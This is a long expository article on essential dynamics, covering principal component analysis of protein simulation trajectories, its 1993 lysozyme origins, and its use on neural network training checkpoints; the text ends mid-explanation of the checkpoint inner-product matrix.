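# Essential dynamics: principal component analysis from protein simulation to neural network training

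## Protein simulations, training runs and principal component analysis

Essential dynamics is a method for describing how a protein moves. A researcher simulates the protein on a computer, saves its shape thousands of times, and looks for the few collective motions that account for most of the change. Principal component analysis (PCA), a statistical technique from the early twentieth century, picks out those motions. Amadei, Linssen and Berendsen (1993) named the procedure in *Essential Dynamics of Proteins*. In *Investigating causality between principal components in protein dynamics*, Banerjee, Hassanali and Laio (2026) still count PCA among the most widely used tools for studying folded proteins.

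Researchers also run the same calculation on neural networks, using copies of a network saved during training in place of the saved shapes of a protein. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, trace the technique to the 1993 paper and also call it trajectory PCA. Unlike that name, which describes only the calculation, "essential dynamics" also implies that the large collective motions are the ones that matter and that the many small fluctuations around them are close to irrelevant.

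### Simulating a protein

A protein is a chain of amino acids, usually folded into a compact shape, and its atoms move constantly. Laboratory methods such as X-ray crystallography generally yield only an average structure, but a molecular dynamics simulation computes how the atoms move. *Molecular dynamics simulation for all* (Hollingsworth and Dror, 2018) explains the procedure for biologists. The simulation starts from the positions of all the atoms in the protein and the surrounding water. It computes the force on each atom from all the others, uses Newton's laws to update every velocity and position by a small amount, then repeats these steps from the new positions.

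The forces come from a force field, a set of formulas with terms for electrical attraction and repulsion, the spring-like stretching of chemical bonds, and several other interactions. Chemists fit these formulas to quantum-mechanical calculations and, typically, to experimental measurements, so the forces are approximate. In an ordinary simulation the protein can bend, twist and unfold, but no covalent bond forms or breaks.

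Each time step has to be very short, typically a few femtoseconds (a femtosecond is 10⁻¹⁵ seconds), or the calculation becomes unstable. Functionally important changes of shape take nanoseconds, microseconds or longer, so a typical simulation needs millions or billions of steps, according to Hollingsworth and Dror. Banerjee and colleagues worked with a much longer simulation, which covers a millisecond of the motion of ubiquitin, a small protein. At two femtoseconds a step, that would take 500 billion steps.

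The program saves a frame, a record of the atomic positions, at regular intervals rather than at every step. In one of their 1993 lysozyme simulations, Amadei and colleagues saved one frame every 250 steps. Each frame lists three coordinates for each atom, so a system of N atoms gives 3N numbers. The 1,258 atoms in that simulation give 3,774 numbers per frame. Researchers often shorten the list by keeping only one carbon atom for each amino acid.

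The 3N numbers for each frame are the coordinates of a single point in a space of 3N dimensions, and the whole simulation is a path, or trajectory, through that space. Two bonded atoms stay at nearly the same distance from each other, and atoms packed inside the fold cannot pass through their neighbours, so there are many directions in which the point hardly moves. Amadei and colleagues called such a direction a near-constraint, because one can treat the point's position along it as fixed.

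Hollingsworth and Dror point out that molecular systems are chaotic, so a tiny change at the start, such as a different velocity for one water molecule, will often produce a substantially different trajectory. No single trajectory is definitive, and careful researchers therefore run several simulations under each condition, often from the same atomic positions with new random velocities.

### Training a network

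A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training usually begins with random weights. As Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* describes it, the system makes predictions for a batch of examples and compares them with the correct answers, and the size of the error is called the loss. The training program then calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the loss, and shifts all the weights slightly in that direction at once.

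This procedure is called stochastic gradient descent. The gradient is the list of slopes that shows how the loss changes with each weight. The method is "stochastic" because each step uses a small random sample of the data, so its direction is partly noise. According to a glossary from Calvin University, this noise leaves the weights near a minimum of the loss rather than exactly at it.

A network with d weights is a point in a space of d dimensions, and each update moves the point a little. Carroll and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Even these had 2.65 million weights each, so each training run was a path through a space of 2.65 million dimensions.

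The counterpart of a saved frame is a checkpoint, a copy of the weights at a given training step. Checkpoints are large files, and researchers tend to have far fewer of them than protein researchers have frames. For *SwaFlow* (2026), a suite of language models made for studying training, the developers saved a full state every 20 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and released 386 states from several runs. The release described in *Olmo 3* (2025) covers every stage and checkpoint of a language model's training. Outside researchers often use only a selection. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses 27 checkpoints of Pythia, an older language model, to cover 143,000 training steps, and 11 of them are from step 512 or earlier. A network changes fastest at the start of training, so researchers commonly space their checkpoints more closely there,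 whereas frames of a protein simulation normally come at equal intervals.

Weights are awkward to analyse with PCA. There are usually too many of them, as the 2025 ICLR Blogposts tutorial *How to visualize training dynamics in neural networks* notes. They also describe the network's behaviour only indirectly. For example, swapping two units in the same layer, along with all their connections, changes the list of weights but none of the outputs.

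Researchers therefore often describe a checkpoint by what it computes. They run every checkpoint on the same set of inputs and record the outputs. Carroll and colleagues used 512 input sequences and took the network's prediction at 16 positions in each, which gave 8,192 numbers per checkpoint. These numbers are the checkpoint's coordinates in function space, where a network's position is given by its outputs on fixed inputs. They are a sample of the function, since a complete description would need its output on every possible input. The training run becomes a path through 8,192 dimensions instead of 2.65 million.

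In that experiment each output was a predicted quantity. A language model's raw outputs are instead numbers called logits, one for each possible next token. Raising the constant e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results gives the probabilities. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%.

### Principal component analysis

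The data from each system now form a table with one row for each saved state and one column for each coordinate. The next step is to find the principal components of each table, and *Principal component analysis* (Jolliffe and Cadima, 2016) gives the standard definition.

The analyst first computes the mean of each column and subtracts it, so that the cloud of points is centred on the origin. The next step is the covariance matrix C, a square table with a row and a column for every coordinate. Its entry for coordinates i and j is an average over all the states:

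C_ij = average of (x_i − mean of x_i)(x_j − mean of x_j)

Each diagonal entry, where i and j are the same, is the variance of a single coordinate. An off-diagonal entry is positive if the two coordinates tend to rise and fall together, negative if one tends to rise as the other falls, and zero if they have no linear relation. For N atoms, the matrix has 3N rows and 3N columns.

The analyst then looks for the direction in which the cloud is widest. Let a be a vector of length one. The variance of the points along a is aᵀCa, where ᵀ turns the column of numbers into a row. Maximising this quantity while holding the length of a at one leads to the equation

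Ca = λa

A vector that satisfies this equation is an eigenvector of C: the matrix stretches or shrinks it without turning it off its own line. The number λ is its eigenvalue. Multiplying both sides by aᵀ gives aᵀCa = λ, so the eigenvalue is exactly the variance along that direction. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is the first principal component. The second is the direction of greatest variance among all those at right angles to the first, and so on down to directions in which the system barely moves. (Usage varies. Jolliffe and Cadima reserve the term "principal component" for the positions of the data along an eigenvector, while Banerjee and colleagues apply it to the eigenvector itself, which is the sense adopted from here on.)

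Finally, the analyst projects each centred state onto each component by multiplying matching coordinates and adding the products. The result, called a score, is the state's position along that component. A component's explained variance is its eigenvalue divided by the sum of all eigenvalues. That sum equals the total variance of the original coordinates because rotating the axes does not change the total spread of the points.

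The four points (2,2), (1,−1), (−1,1) and (−2,−2) illustrate the method. Both coordinates average zero, so there is no mean to subtract. The variance of the first coordinate is (4 + 1 + 1 + 4)/4 = 2.5, and the second has the same variance. The covariance between them is (4 − 1 − 1 + 4)/4 = 1.5. The covariance matrix therefore has 2.5 in both diagonal entries and 1.5 in the other two.

Multiplying this matrix by (1,1) gives (4,4), so the diagonal direction (1,1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 4. Multiplying it by (1,−1) gives (1,−1) back, so (1,−1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1. The eigenvalues add up to 5, as do the two original variances, so the components explain 4/5 (80%) and 1/5 (20%) of the variance. The scores below use both eigenvectors scaled to length one.

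| Point | Score on component 1 | Score on component 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (2,2) | 2.83 | 0 |
| (1,−1) | 0 | 1.41 |
| (−1,1) | 0 | −1.41 |
| (−2,−2) | −2.83 | 0 |

Jolliffe and Cadima divide by one less than the number of points, which here is 3 instead of 4. This raises both eigenvalues by a third but does not change the percentages.

The table also shows that a component can explain most of the variance and still fail to distinguish some points. Jolliffe and Cadima describe 70% of the total variance as a common, if subjective, threshold for deciding how many components to keep. The first component easily passes this threshold, but it gives the points (1,−1) and (−1,1) the same score of zero.

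The sign of a component is arbitrary. Using (−1,−1) instead of (1,1) would have worked equally well and changed the sign of every score, so whether a score rises or falls over time means nothing by itself. The number of saved states also limits the number of components. Amadei and colleagues noted that with S states, at most S − 1 eigenvalues differ from zero. The 27 Pythia checkpoints could therefore yield at most 26 components with any variance, however many outputs one recorded.

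### The order of the states

The calculation does not use time, because each entry of the covariance matrix is an average over the states, and an average does not depend on the order of its terms. Jolliffe and Cadima's first example uses data with no time variable, consisting of nine measurements on each of 88 fossil teeth from an early mammal. The first component explains 78.8% of the variance and corresponds to the overall size of a tooth. The second explains 16.7% and corresponds to an aspect of its shape.

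Suppose the four points above are successive states of a system, in the order of the table. The first score then goes 2.83, 0, 0, −2.83, which looks like a passage from one side to the other with a pause in the middle. If the system instead visited (2,2), (−2,−2), (1,−1) and (−1,1), the first score would go 2.83, −2.83, 0, 0, a sudden leap followed by a partial return. Both orders give the same covariance matrix, and therefore the same components and the same 80% and 20% shares of the variance.

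Researchers can describe drift, jumps or stages only after PCA, by plotting the scores against time. The plot of one component's scores is called a score curve. *Machine Learning in Molecular Dynamics Simulations of Biomolecular Systems* (2022) notes that PCA is sensitive to large-amplitude changes but not necessarily to dependence over time.

The same limitation affects what it means for components to be uncorrelated. The products of the two scores in each row of the table add up to zero, as they always do for two different components, but this holds only for scores at the same moment. In the table, a high first score at one step comes just before a positive second score at the next. Banerjee and colleagues explain that real protein motions generally show such delayed correlations. In ubiquitin, they found that the present score on the first component helped to predict future scores on the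 second and third more than the reverse. Two components with zero correlation can also depend on each other. In the four-point example, the second score is nonzero exactly when the first is zero, so knowing one gives information about the other. A component therefore does not necessarily correspond to a separate mechanism.

### What the protein method takes for granted

David and Jacobs (2014) write in *Principal Component Analysis* that one can perform PCA on any high-dimensional dataset, and that the method does not depend on the model behind the simulation. PCA finds straight directions and uses only variances and covariances, so it can miss or distort curved relations among the coordinates. The *Covariance analysis* page in the manual for GROMACS, a widely used simulation program, gives "principal component analysis" and "essential dynamics" as two names for the same calculation.

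Researchers who use that calculation on proteins still rely on a lot of physical knowledge. A protein that drifts and tumbles in water changes all its coordinates without changing its shape, so David and Jacobs tell the analyst to align the frames before computing covariances. The theory of Amadei and colleagues assumes a protein in equilibrium at a given temperature, fluctuating without any overall trend. Training, by contrast, starts from random weights and deliberately moves the network away from them over thousands of updates. Which parts of the protein method depend on facts about proteins, and which would hold for any path through a high-dimensional space?

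## How essential dynamics was introduced and tested on lysozyme

Protein scientists began using PCA through their work on the physics of vibrations, when simulations were too short to show much else. Kitao (2022) notes in *Principal Component Analysis and Related Methods for Investigating the Dynamics of Biological Macromolecules* that the first molecular dynamics simulation of a protein, in 1977, covered 8.8 picoseconds (a picosecond is 1,000 femtoseconds). It simulated bovine pancreatic trypsin inhibitor, a small protein used in many of the early studies, in a vacuum. The slowest vibration of a typical small protein takes about that long to complete one cycle, so the simulation could hardly sample the largest motions.

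### Vibrations around a single shape

Normal mode analysis avoids this problem by not simulating anything. The analyst starts from one shape of the protein, at the bottom of a valley in its energy, and treats the valley as a parabola:

V ≈ ½ Σ F_ij q_i q_j

Here q_i is the displacement of coordinate i from the bottom of the valley, multiplied by the square root of the atom's mass. F_ij describes how the energy curves as coordinates i and j change together. Hayward and de Groot, in *Normal Modes and Essential Dynamics*, explain that the eigenvectors of the matrix F are the normal modes. In each mode the atoms swing back and forth at a single frequency, independently of what the other modes are doing. Every mode holds the same average energy at a given temperature, so the stiff, fast ones move little and the soft, slow ones move a lot:

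variance of a mode = k_B T / ω²

In this formula, T is the temperature, k_B is Boltzmann's constant and ω is the mode's angular frequency. A mode with one tenth the frequency of another has 100 times its variance.

A few slow modes therefore account for most of a protein's movement. Eight years before essential dynamics was named, Levitt, Sander and Stern (1985), in *Protein Normal-mode Dynamics*, calculated the modes of four proteins, using the angles of rotation about chemical bonds as coordinates. Between 1% and 3% of the modes accounted for about 70% of the motion of the backbone, the chain running through the protein. One of the four was lysozyme, an enzyme that breaks down the cell walls of bacteria, which they described with 471 angles. Its slowest and largest mode, with a period of 11.2 picoseconds, opened and closed the active site, the cleft where the enzyme does its chemical work.

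The weak point was the harmonic approximation, which treats the energy valley as a parabola. Go, Noguti and Nishikawa tested it on trypsin inhibitor in *Dynamics of a Small Globular Protein in Terms of Low-Frequency Vibrational Modes* (1983). Most modes with periods shorter than about 0.7 picoseconds were harmonic at room temperature, meaning that the restoring force was proportional to the displacement, as in an ideal spring. Slower modes showed some anharmonicity, and those with periods longer than about 1.1 picoseconds mainly determined how far the atoms moved. The approximation was therefore least reliable for the motions that mattered most. Hayward and de Groot write that at body temperature it "breaks down spectacularly". A real protein crosses energy barriers of various heights and visits many valleys.

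### From vibrations to covariances

Longer simulations offered a way to include those crossings. For a perfectly harmonic system, the covariance matrix C and the curvature matrix F determine each other at a given temperature, since C = k_B T F⁻¹. Quasi-harmonic analysis therefore measures the covariances in a simulation and calculates the frequencies that would have produced them. Kitao traces the method to a 1981 paper by Karplus and Kushick, who wanted to estimate a molecule's configurational entropy (roughly, how wide a range of shapes it can take). *Quasi-harmonic method for studying very low frequency modes in proteins* (Levy, Srinivasan and colleagues, 1984) used it to study slow vibrations and flexible paths.

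Quasi-harmonic analysis is PCA on mass-weighted coordinates, but it converts the variance of each component into a frequency as if the motion were that of a spring. Suppose a loop of the protein spends half its time in each of two positions, with quick jumps between them. The variance is large, so the formula gives a low frequency, although nothing is oscillating at that frequency.

In *Collective motions in proteins* (1991), Ichiye and Karplus analyzed the covariances directly, without using the frequencies. They compared simulations of trypsin inhibitor with normal mode calculations and found many of the same correlated movements in both. Anharmonic effects mattered somewhat for the larger collective motions but not for local fluctuations, and water affected long-range motions.

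Their matrix was coarser than the one used in PCA. For N atoms it had N rows and N columns, and each entry recorded whether two atoms tended to move in the same or opposite directions. If one atom moves east whenever another moves north, their entry is zero. Amadei and colleagues pointed out that the full matrix, with three rows and three columns for each atom, also captures such perpendicular movements, as well as twisting.

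Of the earlier work, Angel Garcia's was closest to the 1993 paper. In 1992 he reported that the collective motions of crambin, a small protein simulated in water, jumped rapidly from one centre to another and then made small, damped movements around the new centre. *Abstract of Talk by Angel E. Garcia* extends this description to several proteins, reporting that they sample many local energy minima and that nonlinear motions account for most of the atomic fluctuations. Amadei and colleagues do not cite Garcia, but they do cite Horiuchi and Go, who had projected simulations of human lysozyme onto its normal modes and found the slow motions confined to narrower ranges than the harmonic approximation predicts.

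### The two changes of 1993

Amadei and colleagues said their analysis differed from harmonic and quasi-harmonic analyses in two ways. They left out the atomic masses, and they did not try to describe the large motions as harmonic, or even as independent of one another.

Essential dynamics leaves out atomic masses, so a given shift of a hydrogen atom counts as much as the same shift of a carbon atom. In quasi-harmonic analysis, the carbon's shift would add 12 times as much to the variance, because carbon is 12 times heavier. Without masses, an eigenvalue no longer corresponds to a frequency, but Amadei and colleagues did not need frequencies. They were looking for directions in which the protein barely moves, which they could find from positions alone.

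Omitting mass weighting made no difference when the lysozyme analysis used only one carbon atom per amino acid. These atoms all have the same mass, so weighting would have multiplied every eigenvalue by the same number and left the components unchanged. But the omission matters a great deal for neural networks, whose outputs have no masses.

The other difference is that the authors interpreted only the small motions as harmonic, like those of a spring. A harmonic description of the large motions, they wrote, would reduce a protein's mechanics to "the level of uninteresting vibrations". Their scheme divides the components into a few that may move in any way, which make up the essential subspace, and many near-constraints, which behave like very stiff springs and have narrow, bell-shaped distributions around zero. PCA ranks components but does not divide them, so the authors had to show that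 real data fall into these two groups.

### Two simulations of lysozyme

They chose lysozyme from hen egg white, which has 129 amino acids, and analysed two simulations of it.

They ran the vacuum simulation themselves, starting from a crystal structure. It covered 1 nanosecond (1,000 picoseconds) at 298 kelvin (about 25 °C) in steps of two femtoseconds, with bond lengths held fixed. With one frame every 0.5 picoseconds, it produced 2,000 frames. A colleague, Alan Mark, provided the simulation in water, which surrounded the protein with 5,345 water molecules at 300 kelvin and covered 900 picoseconds. With one frame every 0.05 picoseconds, it produced 18,000 frames, although neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

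After superimposing the frames to remove drift and tumbling, the authors built three covariance matrices. One used the central carbon atom (the alpha carbon) of each amino acid in the vacuum simulation, which gives 129 × 3 = 387 coordinates. Another used the same atoms in the water simulation. The largest used all 3,792 coordinates of the protein's atoms in water, leaving out the water itself. Most of the published results come from the water simulation:

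| | Alpha carbons only | All protein atoms |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | 387 | 3,792 |
| Components holding 90% of the variance | 20 | 35 |
| Those components as a share of all coordinates | 5.2% | 0.9% |
| Components with unsettled or non-Gaussian scores | only among the first 10 | only among the first 10 |
| Computer time to find the components | 24 seconds | 20.4 hours |

The paper's claim that the essential subspace has less than 1% of the original dimensions fits the all-atom analysis, but the share is about five times larger when only alpha carbons are included. Going from alpha carbons to all atoms increases the number of coordinates almost tenfold, while the number of components needed rises only from 20 to 35. The percentage therefore depends heavily on how many atoms the analyst includes, and the absolute number of components is more informative.

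The authors then plotted the scores of components 1 to 10, 20 and 50 against time. Some of the first ten scores were still wandering after 900 picoseconds, while those of components 20 and 50 fluctuated quickly around zero. They also compared each score's distribution with a Gaussian (bell curve) of the same mean and variance. Only components among the first ten deviated from the Gaussian.

Amadei and colleagues expected a Gaussian distribution for a motion that is harmonic, independent and already in equilibrium. A lopsided or double-peaked distribution can therefore mean that the protein is moving among several energy valleys, or that the simulation stopped before the motion had covered its range. The scores that had not settled and those with non-Gaussian distributions both belong to the first ten components, so this experiment cannot separate the two explanations. Later work on random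 diffusion gave more reason to doubt that such distributions show several energy valleys.

Plots of pairs of scores against each other showed whether the protein visited all the combinations expected from independent motions. For components 1 and 2, and for components 2 and 3, it kept to a narrower region, which suggests that forces couple these motions and supports the decision not to treat the large motions as separate vibrations. For components 1 and 50, and for 20 and 50, it filled almost the whole expected range. This is some evidence that the small motions do not depend much on the large ones, but it comes from only two pairs out of millions.

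The paper compared the two sets of components from the water simulation by taking the first ten all-atom components, keeping only the entries for alpha carbons, rescaling the results to length one and projecting them onto the alpha-carbon components. The first eight matched. An analyst can therefore leave out nine-tenths of the atoms and still recover the main collective motions, with a tiny fraction of the computation.

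Amadei and colleagues concluded from the same comparison that the essential motion mainly involves the backbone, because alpha carbons accounted for about 20% of the length of each all-atom component but are only about 10% of the atoms. This argument works if "length" means squared length. If all atoms moved equally, the alpha carbons would contribute 10% of the squared length but 32% of the length itself, so 20% of the length itself would mean that they moved less than the average atom.

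### The active-site cleft

Components are lists of numbers, which must be turned back into shapes to see what moves. One picture shows ten frames from the water simulation, 100 picoseconds apart, with only the movement along the first alpha-carbon component kept. The two amino acids that carry out the chemical reaction (numbers 35 and 52 in the chain) stay rigid. The entrance to the cleft around them is very flexible, including five amino acids that help to hold the substrate, the molecule on which the enzyme acts. Other loops of the protein also move. Displacements along each of the first five components produced a large motion in the active site.

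The cleft motion was absent in the vacuum simulation, where most of the large-scale movement occurred in the strand at one end of the protein chain. The authors concluded that simulations in a pure vacuum do not seem suitable for studying biologically relevant motions.

This agrees with what Ichiye and Karplus had found about the importance of water, but the two simulations also used different force fields, so the difference between them may not be due to water alone. The vacuum version replaced full electric charges with dipoles, which weakened the electrical forces, although Amadei and colleagues found that this mainly affected the near-constraints. Each condition was also simulated only once, and two runs of a chaotic system can differ by chance. The normal mode calculation by Levitt and colleagues contained no water, yet the cleft still opened and closed in its slowest mode. It may well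 be that the cleft is flexible without water and that a loose end of the chain dominated the leading components of the vacuum run. Hayward and de Groot describe a similar problem in a simplified model that replaces the forces in a protein with identical springs, where a loosely connected end can show up as one of the slowest modes.

### Three inferences

These results come from two simulations of one protein, one lasting 900 picoseconds and another, in a vacuum, lasting one nanosecond. Amadei and colleagues drew three broader conclusions from them, with varying degrees of caution.

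The paper's abstract says that the large, essential motions "seem to describe" movements relevant to the protein's function, and it calls the remaining ones "irrelevant local fluctuations". The evidence was that the essential motion occurs at the entrance to the active site, and the paper says only that it "possibly" affects how substrates enter and products leave. The study did not simulate a substrate arriving, or alter the protein to test whether a stiffer cleft made the enzyme work less well. The paper also mentions two other enzymes, thermolysin and a relative of subtilisin, where inspection of the leading components had suggested opening and closing of the active site and hinge-bending between two parts of the molecule.

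Later comparisons with experiment strengthened the case. Hayward and de Groot describe work on a different lysozyme, from the virus T4, for which researchers had crystal structures in many conformations. PCA on the crystal structures alone gave a first component that closes the molecule and a second that twists it. Three 1-nanosecond simulations moved along the same directions. Simulated thermolysin also bent at a hinge, much as crystal structures had led researchers to expect. Hayward and de Groot give a general reason to expect a link between a protein's largest motions and its function, which is that both are supposed to exist "by evolutionary design rather than by chance". They treat this as an assumption that experiment must ultimately justify.

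The claim that small motions don't matter has held up less well. PCA ranks motions by size, and some functional motions are small, so a researcher who keeps only the leading components can lose them entirely. Kitao's examples include flips of a single side chain and of the flat group of atoms that links two neighbouring amino acids. In a protein, large size is some evidence that a motion matters, but small size is much weaker evidence that it doesn't.

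"Essential Dynamics of Proteins" says that other globular proteins presumably behave like lysozyme, though the study had looked at only three proteins. It adds that a major change from one folded shape to another might alter the essential subspace, and that unfolding would increase its dimension. The paper argues that the subspace is defined by near-constraints, which come from the mechanical structure of the molecule in a given conformation.

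Later studies support the general pattern for folded proteins. One test compares the variance of each component in a simulation with the variance that normal mode analysis predicts for the same direction. The square root of their ratio is the anharmonicity factor, which equals one for a motion that behaves like a spring. Kitao reports that in simulations of up to 1 nanosecond, most components have a factor close to one. Fewer than 1% have a factor above two, yet anharmonic motions contribute most of the total variance. This is stronger support than the 1993 histograms because the prediction comes from a separate calculation rather than a bell curve fitted to the same scores.

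It also suggests why PCA works so well on proteins. The atoms in a folded protein are packed about as densely as those in some crystals, so an atom moving by itself soon collides with its neighbours. Whole domains and loops can travel further because their atoms move together and don't block each other. The small number of large components therefore has a physical cause in proteins, but finding a similarly small number in another system would not show that it has a similar cause.

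The boldest proposal was to simulate the essential subspace alone. If the coordinates with small motions behave like constraints, one can set them all to zero and solve the equations of motion for the few that remain. The paper gave a mathematical argument that this approximation becomes exact as the small motions become infinitely stiff, and promised a further paper. Simulating ten or twenty coordinates instead of thousands would have saved a great deal of computing.

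According to Hayward and de Groot, the attempts "proved problematic". The large and small motions were coupled in complicated ways, even though the components are at right angles to each other and their scores are uncorrelated. The best position for a small coordinate can shift as a large one changes, so fixing the small coordinate at zero in a simulation produces the wrong forces on the large motion.

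Researchers settled for simulating all the atoms and using the components only to steer the protein's motion. In *An efficient method for sampling the essential subspace of proteins* (1996), Amadei, Linssen and colleagues forced a protein to move along some of its essential coordinates, and it explored more of the essential subspace than in a comparable conventional simulation. A related technique, conformational flooding, adds an artificial energy that pushes the protein out of regions it has already visited. Hayward and de Groot estimate the gain from such methods at up to a factor of ten, provided that an ordinary simulation has first given a reasonable approximation of the components.

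Of the three inferences, this one most directly tested whether the small fluctuations are irrelevant. One can usually ignore them when summarising how a protein has moved, but apparently not when calculating how it will move next.

### How the method spread

The 1993 paper was one of several from the early 1990s that applied PCA to protein simulations and found large, anharmonic collective motions. It differed from the others mostly in emphasis. Amadei and colleagues made the small size of the subspace their central result, showed that alpha carbons were enough to find it, and gave the procedure a name that reflected this result. Their inference from lysozyme later became part of how the method was described. In *A comparison of techniques for calculating protein essential dynamics*, van Aalten and colleagues (1997) introduced essential dynamics as a way to separate large concerted rearrangements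 from "irrelevant fluctuations".

The calculation is now routine. The GROMACS manual explains how to animate a single collective motion by filtering a trajectory to remove all movement except that along one component. MDAnalysis, another widely used package, has a tutorial, *Principal component analysis of a trajectory* (2020), that applies the method to adenylate kinase, an enzyme that changes shape greatly.

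Researchers also use the components to compare different sets of structures. Hayward and de Groot describe combining several simulations into one dataset, running PCA on it, and then plotting each simulation separately on the shared components. This can reveal effects as subtle as that of a single mutation, or the difference between a protein with and without its binding partner. Plotting how often a protein occupies each region along the leading components gives a map of its preferred shapes, if the simulation is long enough.

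More than thirty years after the first applications, Roccatano (2025), in *Principal Component Analysis of Molecular Dynamic Trajectories*, still describes PCA as a central tool for studying motions from the folding of short peptides to the movements of large molecular assemblies. Researchers now often combine it with methods that address its known limitations. Nonlinear techniques can follow curved paths that no straight component describes well. Time-lagged methods compare each frame with a later one to look for the slowest motions rather than the largest. Markov state models divide the trajectory into distinct states and estimate how often the protein passes from one to another.

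## How the calculation is run on checkpoint outputs

Researchers who describe checkpoints by their outputs must first choose which inputs to run them on and which outputs to record.

Three studies of transformers differ in these choices. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, plotted the training of 18 language models on two principal components. They traced the idea to earlier work on neural networks rather than proteins. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, took the name "essential dynamics" from molecular dynamics. A later version of their paper, retitled *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), omits trajectory PCA from its list of methods. Carroll and colleagues then used the technique to compare networks against known mathematical solutions to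 the same task.

### The procedure

Suppose a researcher has T checkpoints from one training run. The calculation takes seven steps:

1. Choose n inputs and keep them fixed.
2. Run every checkpoint on all n inputs, and record m numbers for each input.
3. Join the numbers from each checkpoint, always in the same order, into one vector of length mn.
4. Stack the vectors as the rows of a table X, with T rows and mn columns, and subtract from each column its mean over the checkpoints.
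5. Find the leading principal components of X.
6. Project each row onto those components to get its scores.
7. Smooth the scores if necessary, then plot each one against the training step and pairs of them against each other.

The inputs are kept fixed, like the list of atoms in a protein simulation, so that column 500 refers to the same output on the same input at every checkpoint. If the inputs changed, two rows could differ even if the network had not changed between them.

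The number of inputs can be small. Carroll and colleagues used 512 sequences but also tried 1, 4, 16 and 128, and the score curves from 16 sequences looked somewhat like those from 512. Their sequences all came from one simple rule, and ordinary text varies much more, so a language model would presumably need more inputs.

The score curves in step 7 show when a change happens and how long it takes. The plots of one score against another show the shape of the path but not its speed, so a network that barely changes for 10,000 steps appears only as a clump of points. Hoogland and colleagues recommend checking any shape in these plots against the score curves.

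Smoothing replaces each score with a weighted average of its neighbours, usually with weights that follow a bell curve. Hoogland and colleagues smoothed the scores before measuring how sharply the path bends, which is hard to measure on a jagged line. Carroll and colleagues smoothed them mainly to tell similar curves apart. They also published the raw curves, which is sensible because smoothing can change how a turn looks.

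### Losses, logits and predictions

Olsson and colleagues recorded each model's loss at one random position in each of 10,000 text excerpts of 512 tokens, using the same positions for every model. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the model's probability for the token that actually comes next. Each checkpoint therefore becomes a vector of 10,000 losses, with m equal to 1.

Losses are easy to interpret because a fall in one column means the model has become better at predicting a particular token, and the average of a row is a point on the ordinary loss curve. PCA on losses keeps the per-token detail that the loss curve averages away. The ICLR Blogposts tutorial applies PCA to the losses of a small network learning to add numbers modulo 113, measured on sums left out of the training data.

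The drawback is that a loss depends only on the probability of the correct token. A model that gives the correct token a 20% chance has a loss of 1.61 however it divides the other 80%. If the model shifts that 80% from nonsense to plausible alternatives, the loss at that position need not change.

Hoogland and colleagues used raw outputs instead. Their general definition includes every output on every input, but their language model had a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens, so recording all the logits at 10,000 positions would have produced 50 million columns. They recorded one logit at each position, which reduced the number of columns to 10,000.

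A single logit is less closely tied to behaviour than a loss. If all 5,000 logits at a position rise by 5, the recorded logit changes but the probabilities do not. The model can also make a token more likely without changing its recorded logit, by lowering the logits of other tokens.

Hoogland and colleagues also trained a network on in-context linear regression. Each input is a sequence of pairs (x, y), in which each y is a hidden linear function of its x plus noise. The network has to predict each y from the earlier pairs. They ran its checkpoints on 1,024 sequences of eight pairs and recorded the complete output of 80 numbers per sequence.

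Only eight of those 80 numbers are predictions of y. The loss doesn't include the other 72, so training never directly corrected nine-tenths of the columns. These columns may still contain information about how the network computes its answers. But PCA gives them the same weight as the predictions, so a large component could partly describe drift in outputs that nobody uses.

Carroll and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping only the predictions, 16 for each sequence. They deliberately included the early predictions, which the network makes after seeing few examples. Many regression methods give the same answer when they have enough examples, so it is hard to tell from the late predictions which method a network is using.

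### Several runs in one table

Running PCA separately on two training runs gives different axes with arbitrary signs, so their plots can't be overlaid directly. Olsson and colleagues therefore stacked the checkpoints of several models in one table before running PCA. They did this once for 12 small models and once for six larger ones, then plotted each model separately on its group's shared axes. Protein researchers combine simulations in the same way.

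After stacking, the variance includes differences between the runs as well as changes during each run, so a leading component can reflect either or both.

Carroll and colleagues stacked 24 runs that started from identical weights but had different training data. In 23 of them, the hidden rules came from a fixed list, whose length varied between runs from one rule to 32,768. In the other run, every sequence had a new rule. The 512 test sequences all used the same rule, which appeared on every list, so the researchers could compare the networks on a shared task.

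They then added reference functions, meaning ideal predictors with known formulas. One was ridge regression, a standard method that works for any linear rule. The others were predictors that know the list of rules for a particular run and average over them, giving more weight to the rules that best fit the examples so far. Each predictor's answers on the 512 sequences form a row just like a checkpoint's, and the researchers projected these rows onto the components afterwards. (To land in the right place, a reference row needs the same column means subtracted as the checkpoints.)

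The reference functions took no part in the PCA, so they could not influence its axes. If an axis separates two of them, it does so because the networks' own outputs vary along that axis.

A network that appears close to a reference function in such a plot may still be far from it. The first two components in this study explained 27.5% of the variance, so the two could still differ considerably in the other dimensions. Carroll and colleagues therefore also measured the distances in the full space.

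The resulting tables have very different proportions:

| Study | Rows (checkpoints) | Columns (numbers per checkpoint) |
|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues, small models | 12 × 200 = 2,400 | 10,000 |
| Olsson and colleagues, larger models | at most 6 × 15 = 90 | 10,000 |
| Hoogland and colleagues, language model | up to 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Hoogland and colleagues, regression | 5,000 | 1,024 × 80 = 81,920 |
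| Carroll and colleagues | 24 × 2,203 = 52,872 | 512 × 16 = 8,192 |

### Decomposing the smaller matrix

All but the last of these tables have fewer rows than columns, so the calculation can be made much smaller. The covariance matrix has a row and a column for every output. For the regression network of Hoogland and colleagues, the matrix is 81,920 × 81,920. Its 6.7 billion entries take up about 54 gigabytes at the usual eight bytes each.

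The alternative is a matrix with a row and a column for every checkpoint. Its entry for checkpoints s and t is their inner product: multiply the two centred rows entry by entry and add up the results. With 5,000 checkpoints this matrix has 25 million entries and takes up 0.2 gigabytes. In symbols, the two matrices are

C = XᵀX / T (the covariance matrix, mn by mn)

G = XXᵀ (the inner products, T by T)

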